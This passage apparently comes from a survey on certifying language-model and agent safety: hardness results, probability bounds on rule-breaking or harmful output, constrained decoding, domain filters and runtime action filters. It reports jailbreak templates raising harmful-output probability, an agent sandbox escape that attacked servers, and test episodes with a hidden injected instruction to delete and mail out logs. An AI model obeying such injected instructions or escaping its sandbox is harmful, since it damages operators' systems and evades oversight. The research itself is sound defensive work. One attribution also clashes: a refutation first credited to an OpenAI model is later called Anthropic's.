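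The problem is PSPACE-complete even when the verifier can read the agent's description and look for shortcuts, and even for one fixed agent with varying inputs and windows. This agent mostly chooses its next symbol by looking up the three oldest symbols in its window in a fixed table. The window holds a snapshot of a Turing machine's memory, which the agent gradually rewrites into the next snapshot. So an agent's long-term behaviour can be hard to predict even when each step is very simple. However, Franco and Gershenson designed this agent for the proof and don't show that trained models behave like it.

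Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that undecidability means no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but one can still prove a particular program safe by finding an invariant. Safety is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every input and every number of steps. One violation refutes it, but no finite list of passed tests proves it unless the list is known to be complete. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a tested sandbox and attacked servers of the company Hugging Face.

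Kang and Kim also prove that guiding the search with an AI system doesn't make an undecidable problem decidable. For any computable rule for when to give up, the search will miss infinitely many cases. A stronger AI system may still find more safety proofs, and a proof checker can confirm each of them. Their undecidability argument assumes that a program can carry out any computation before it causes a violation. A model with a finite window and no outside memory can't do this, so the only obstacle for such a model is the size of the search.

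### Hard classes can contain easy models

Hardness results describe the worst models in a class, so an individual model can still be easy to certify. For example, Jiang and Haghtalab bound the length of hidden states. If the forbidden region lies entirely beyond that bound, the model can never enter it. Checking this takes little computation, even though no algorithm can answer the same question for every model and region.

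Sälzer and colleagues proved an undecidability theorem ruling out automatic methods that are both sound and complete. They point out that existing transformer verifiers are incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply to those verifiers. Worst cases may also be rare in practice. The best verifiers settled every question about the competition's collision-avoidance networks, despite the exponential number of possible cases.

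It is unclear whether trained language models are closer to the easy or the hard end. The EXPSPACE proof relies on exact counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode them. They call the evidence mixed on whether training can produce such compact models. But as the Llama 4 experiment shows, a model that follows instructions can also carry out algorithms written in its prompt, so a certificate for all prompts would have to cover prompts that contain algorithms.

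### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for *n* true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

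Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive specific lower bounds on running time from NP-hardness. For example, they could translate a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables into a network with about *n* neurons, and conclude that verifying the network takes exponential time in the number of neurons. Such lower bounds have lost their support. A complete verifier whose running time doesn't grow exponentially is now easier to imagine, although a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically provide one.

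The NP-hardness results, including Ataei's for a single attention head, still stand because nobody has settled whether P equals NP. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow. With *n* = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for one that takes 2ⁿ.

The EXPSPACE result doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably require exponential memory, and therefore at least exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues expect doubly exponential time under standard assumptions. No one has proved this, but a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not refute it. The undecidability results don't depend on assumptions about running time, so no faster algorithm can overturn them.

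## What can be guaranteed about generated text today?

The hardness results concern claims about every text a model might read or write. The methods that already work on full-size language models give weaker guarantees. Most bound the probability that the model's answer to a single prompt breaks a rule, usually a rule about the text rather than the activations.

Plain sampling can produce any token string, so if some string breaks a rule, we can guarantee only that the rule is broken with probability at most *p*, not that it is never broken. Such a bound is much easier to prove for text than for activations, because one run of the model on a known text gives the exact probability of every possible next token, apart from rounding. The verifier doesn't have to enclose a set of activations, so attention and depth no longer loosen the bounds. The remaining difficulty is the enormous number of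 possible texts.

### Bounds from a growing tree

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that explores the most probable texts first. It needs a prefix-closed rule, meaning that once a partial answer breaks the rule, every continuation of it does too. A ban on the shell command "rm", which deletes files, is prefix-closed because no later token can remove the command. A rule that the answer must be a date such as 2024-10-15 is not prefix-closed, because the partial answer "2024" breaks it but can still become a date. The rule becomes prefix-closed if it requires only that the text so far can be continued into a date.

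BEAVER stores partial answers in a tree called a token trie. Each edge carries a token and its probability, and a node's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root. The leaves form the frontier and are either finished answers, which end with the end-of-text token, or still open. At each step, BEAVER picks the open leaf with the highest probability and runs the model on it once. It then adds a child for every next token that the rule allows and permanently discards the others.

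The probability *P* that the model gives a compliant answer then satisfies

Σ (finished leaves) ≤ P ≤ Σ (finished leaves) + Σ (open leaves)

The lower bound holds because every finished leaf is a compliant answer. For the upper bound, Suresh and colleagues prove by induction that every compliant answer is either a finished leaf or a continuation of an open one. A leaf's continuations can't have more total probability than the leaf itself. Expanding a leaf only divides its probability into finished, violating and open parts, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises.

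Suppose the first expansion leaves 0.50 of the probability finished and compliant, 0.02 violating and 0.48 open. Expanding the open 0.48 then splits it into 0.36 compliant, 0.048 violating and 0.072 open.

| Stage | Finished and compliant | Violating | Open | Bounds on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| First expansion | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | [0.50, 0.98] |
| Second expansion | 0.86 | 0.068 | 0.072 | [0.86, 0.932] |

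The probability that the model fails to comply is therefore between 6.8% and 14%. The gap between the bounds always equals the open probability.

Random sampling can produce the same kind of bounds if the tester adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers drawn. But repeated answers don't tighten the bounds, and the model has to finish every answer even if the first token already breaks the rule. In a toy example with shell commands, ten samples took 34 model runs and contained only four distinct answers, which gave bounds of [0.448, 0.93]. BEAVER reached [0.7, 0.8] with ten model runs.

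Suresh and colleagues tested twelve models on four safety tasks. Most of the prompts press the model to break the rule. The last column gives the average probability that BEAVER proved to lie on outputs that break the rule.

| Task | Prompts | Token limit | Judge | Proved violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure program code | 204 | 32 | Detector of known vulnerability patterns | 8.1% |
| Leaked email addresses | 100 | 16 | List of known addresses | 2.0% |
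| Toxic continuations | 318 | 32 | Detoxify, a trained classifier | 3.5% |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 320 | 48 | Program that detects agreement | 2.2% |

The calculation took between 9 and 19 seconds per prompt on average. *Beaver*, in the version listed at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, reports bounds six to eight times tighter than the baseline's for the same amount of computation. It also reports finding three to four times as many high-risk cases.

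A fifth task, with 100 mathematics problems, shows how wide the bounds are. Here *P* is the probability of a correct formula, averaged over the problems. Both methods could run the model up to 100 times per problem.

| Model | Bounds from sampling | Bounds from BEAVER | Width of BEAVER's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35–70% | 39.5–43.9% | 4.4 points |
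| Qwen3-30B | 38–54% | 40.4–42.6% | 2.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43–55% | 43.5–45.4% | 1.9 points |

These bounds separate only two of the three larger models, although Suresh and colleagues write that they put all three in a clear order. Llama-3.3-70B is provably better than Qwen3-30B on these problems, because its lower bound of 43.5% is above Qwen3-30B's upper bound of 42.6%. The interval for Qwen2.5-14B overlaps both of the others.

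Some of the safety rules are prefix-closed only by definition. An answer counts as toxic as soon as any prefix scores above 0.5, even if the complete text would score lower, for example because it quotes an insult and then condemns it. A leaked address that ends in ".co" could also still turn into a different one that ends in ".com". An upper bound on violations counted this way also holds for the finished text, but the lower bound may not, because some of the counted violations may disappear by the end.

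The method works best on short answers. If every token of the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4% and a 500-token answer about 10⁻²³. Finding enough finished answers of that length to cover a meaningful share of the total probability would take an impractical number of runs, and until then the upper bound on the probability of a violation would stay close to 1. Changing the temperature or other decoding settings requires a new tree.

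The five tasks above all concern text, but a tree of this kind could also support a claim about activations. The rule "no activation so far lies in the forbidden region" is prefix-closed, because later tokens don't change earlier activations. The verifier could check the rule exactly each time it ran the model on a node. For one prompt and a short horizon, this would give sound bounds on the probability of entering the region without propagating any sets.

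### Trees with missing branches

A much smaller tree can show how much probability a model gives to harmful continuations even when it refuses. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) keep the most probable tokens at each step until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two, and stop after eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judges each continuation, and they add up the probabilities of those it labels harmful.

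The researchers tested four models on 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, none gave a harmful answer. The table shows the probability of harmful answers in the tree for the plain requests, and the highest value after rewriting the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain requests | Worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
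| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |

These figures are lower bounds on the probability of harmful output, as measured by this judge. An upper bound would also have to include the probability of all the discarded branches. If the retained tokens covered 99% of the probability at every step, the discarded branches would make up at most 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Limiting the search to two tokens per step can make that share much larger, so Llama's 0.002 does not certify that the model is safe.

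Eight tokens are also too few for most harmful instructions, so the judge is probably reacting to signs that the model is about to comply. The measure still has some value for predicting harmful answers. Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the probability of harmful continuations in the tree and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. The measure was less reliable for choosing a single attack. Against a version of DeepSeek-R1, 73% of the automated searches produced a working jailbreak, but the prompt with the highest measure worked in only 32% of the searches.

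Spieker and colleagues also leave out improbable tokens, but they record how much probability they drop. Their map of a model's outputs sends every token with a probability below 0.5% to one special state and every run that reaches 20 tokens unfinished to another. The true probability of a property of finished outputs then satisfies

P(map) ≤ P(model) ≤ P(map) + P(dropped) + P(unfinished)

The best-trained version of the manufacturing model produces a well-formed plan with an average probability between 0.974 and 1.000. Keeping rarer tokens narrows this interval only slightly. Even with a threshold of 0.01%, about 1.9% of the probability remains outside the map.

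A lower bound on the probability of good outputs also gives an upper bound on the probability of bad ones. If at least 90% of the probability falls on plans with their operations in the right order, at most 10% can fall on plans in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues could prove this bound for 25% of the test inputs when the model was trained on 10% of the data, for 97% when it was trained on 30%, and for all of them when it was trained on 50% or more.

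The method was then applied to a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, and RDKit, a chemistry program, checks whether a string describes a possible molecule. Building the map took eight minutes per prompt on average. For 90 of the 200 prompts, the map contained at least one valid molecule. In these maps, finished strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average and valid molecules for 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability of finished strings was on chemically impossible ones. For the other 110 prompts, the map contained no valid molecule, which doesn't prove that the model can't produce one.

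### What 3,000 clean samples prove

Sampling avoids the tree. Nazeri and colleagues draw independent answers to one prompt, count the harmful ones and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

The calculation is simplest when no answer in the sample is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *q*, the chance that 3,000 answers are all harmless is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. For *q* = 0.1%, this is 0.0497. A rate of 0.1% or more would therefore produce no harmful answers less than 5% of the time, so a tester who finds none can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the permitted error for the lower bound and gives an upper bound of 0.12%.

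If all *n* samples are clean, the one-sided upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/*n*. Showing that harm occurs less than once in a million answers therefore takes about three million clean samples. The tester has to fix the number of samples in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. Unlike the tree methods, sampling gives equally tight bounds for long and short answers. It also doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or a prefix-closed rule.

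When harm is rare, sampling usually can't show that it is possible. Nazeri and colleagues therefore add a guided search that gives a deterministic lower bound on the probability of harm. They average the model's activations over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless answers to the prompt, and use the difference between the two averages as a harmful direction. The search prioritizes partial answers that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. Whenever the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops exploring that branch. The total is a valid lower bound even if the direction is useless, because it counts only harmful answers that the search has found.

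With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability that Llama-3.2-3B answers one dangerous question harmfully at a temperature of 1. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. For a similar question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the bounds were 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 26%. The upper bound was higher because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen sampled answers. These tests counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so a refusal that mentioned one would also count.

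The methods compare as follows. Each of them gives a separate result for every prompt.

| Method | Kind of bound | Token limit in the tests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Deterministic, from both sides | 16 to 48 | Programs, a list and a classifier |
| Bounded continuation tree | Deterministic, harm from below only | 8 | Language model |
| Probabilistic model checking | Deterministic, from both sides | 20 | Ordering rule or chemistry program |
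| Clopper-Pearson interval | Statistical, 95% confidence | 128 | List of words |
| Guided search | Deterministic, harm from below only | 128 | List of words |

"Deterministic" describes only the calculation. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, all five methods overlook it too.

### Masking tokens

These bounds describe a model as it is, but an operator who can change the system can obtain stronger guarantees, much as a contraction penalty in training made state-space models easier to bound. The simplest change is constrained decoding. Before the model draws each token, the software sets the score of every candidate that would break the rule to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero.

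Masking the model's next-token choices can now guarantee that its output never breaks a prefix-closed rule. The empty answer obeys the rule, and every step keeps the text compliant. The proof holds for any prompt, length and weights because it concerns the software around the network. For example, if the answer must be a date and the text so far is "2024-1", the mask permits only 0, 1 and 2 as the next character.

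The guarantee holds only if a program can correctly decide whether text follows the rule. The program has to check the text rather than individual tokens, since a model that can't use the token "rm" may still write "r" followed by "m". It also needs a fallback for when no permitted token is left, such as ending the run. The rule has to be formal. A mask can exclude the command "rm", but other commands delete files too, and no program can list every harmful sentence.

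Masking can also lower answer quality. Suppose a model begins 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B, and 1% of the continuations of A and all continuations of B obey the rule. Among the model's compliant answers, only about 8% begin with A. If a mask acts only when a token would break the rule, 90% of the answers still begin with A, and the mask then forces them into continuations that were very unlikely.

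An operator could treat a forbidden region of activations in a similar way. The software would draw a token, compute its activations and discard the token if any of them lay in the region. If every candidate failed, it would end the run. No activation of the generated text would then lie in the region. This check would be exact, whereas a learned monitor only estimates whether a problem will occur later. But the guarantee would cover only the text that the system keeps, because the network would still compute the forbidden activations of the discarded tokens.

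### Keeping a model on its subject

Some operators mainly want a model to stick to one subject, such as health advice. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of off-topic answers for every possible prompt. Its method, VALID, adds a small guide model that is trained only on texts about the permitted subject and does not receive the user's prompt.

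The main model L proposes an answer *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*. The system accepts the answer if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to the answer and *k* is an adjustable limit. After a rejection, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the system declines to answer. An off-topic answer tends to fail the test because the main model finds it likely and the guide doesn't. For the whole system M, Emde and colleagues prove that

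M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The system can give the answer *y* only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y). The main model proposes *y* with probability L(y|x) in each of at most *T* attempts, so the system gives *y* with probability at most T · 2^(kN) G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt *x*, so no jailbreak can raise it.

For example, with *k* = 5, one attempt and an answer of 20 tokens, if the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.1%), the system gives this answer with a probability of at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻³, the bound is 2⁴⁰, which doesn't restrict the answer because it is above 1.

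Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model, a guide of 184 million parameters, and general-knowledge answers as the forbidden texts. On PubMedQA, a test about medical research, the main model alone scored 73.4%. With the filter, an item counted only if the main model chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer. The score fell to 66.7% when the bound for every forbidden text had to be at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

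The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, not to all of them together. For a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer per year, Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That is enough for a single forbidden answer, but the service handles about 315 million requests a year, so if 10,000 forbidden answers were all just within the limit, it could give one of them about 3,000 times a year. Adding the bounds over all forbidden answers of 20 tokens, with *k* = 5 and one attempt, gives 2¹⁰⁰ times the guide's total probability for them. The result is informative only if that total is below about 10⁻³⁰. Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable and certify a finite collection of forbidden texts instead.

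The method relies on the guide giving forbidden text a very low probability, but the guide scores an answer without its context. As Emde and colleagues point out, "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax reports but a bad one to a question about showers. They add that the guide often can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. So the method can keep a medical chatbot from discussing geography, but not from giving bad medical advice.

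### Certifying an agent's actions

An agent can cause harm through the programs it runs, and those programs are easier to describe than harmful text. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates...* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies reachability analysis to the agent's environment and treats the language model as a black box. A filter between the model and the environment determines which calls the agent may make.

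Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. In the main test, a simulated file system, these were whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has obtained confirmation and has issued a destructive call. Four facts give at most 16 states, however long the agent's transcript becomes. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within *k* more calls from state *s*. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a safe stop. For every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

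V_k(s) = max over permitted calls *a* of Σ P(s′|s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

The maximum covers every way an agent could choose its calls, even if an attacker controls it, so replacing the language model doesn't require a new proof.

The probabilities P(s′|s, a) have to be estimated from logs. Suppose a call has two possible results in a given state, and the probabilities for 50 such cases must be estimated with 95% confidence overall. By Baheri and Wei's formula, 10,000 records per case fix each probability to within about 2 percentage points, while 100 records fix it only to within about 20. The calculation uses the most dangerous probabilities within this range or, if a call has too few records, the worst result that the engineers consider possible. The method then forbids calls one by one until the bound is within the permitted risk. It always permits the call that stops the agent and hands over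 to a person.

On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. In the file system, the logs contained none of the dangerous sequences. A method that relied on the observed frequencies certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust filter blocked the dangerous sequences while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

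Baheri and Wei then tested this filter on seven agents, six of them based on small Qwen2.5 language models, with 150 episodes for each agent. Some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, so the sampling formula bounds the agents' average rate of harm at 0.29% with 95% confidence. At a temperature of zero, the largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks both with and without the filter. One smaller model did better with the filter, because a blocked call led it to get the confirmation it had skipped.

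The certificate assumes that harm is permanent, that stopping is always possible and safe, and that the environment responds the same way to every agent. The engineers also have to know every possible result of each call, though not its probability. The most demanding assumption is that the chosen facts and the current call contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the rest of the transcript can shift the probabilities by a total of η, the bound grows by up to ηT/2 over T calls, so a shift of 0.02 can raise it by as much as 10 percentage points over ten calls. A statistical test on the logs can expose missing facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the facts are complete. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, the test rejected the assumption in four of seven cases.

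The fixed number of calls and small number of states make the problem tractable, whereas predicting an unrestricted agent's behavior can be undecidable. This simplification also limits what the certificate can cover. None of the four facts describes a file's content, so an agent that writes dangerous instructions into a permitted file still counts as safe under the certificate's definition.
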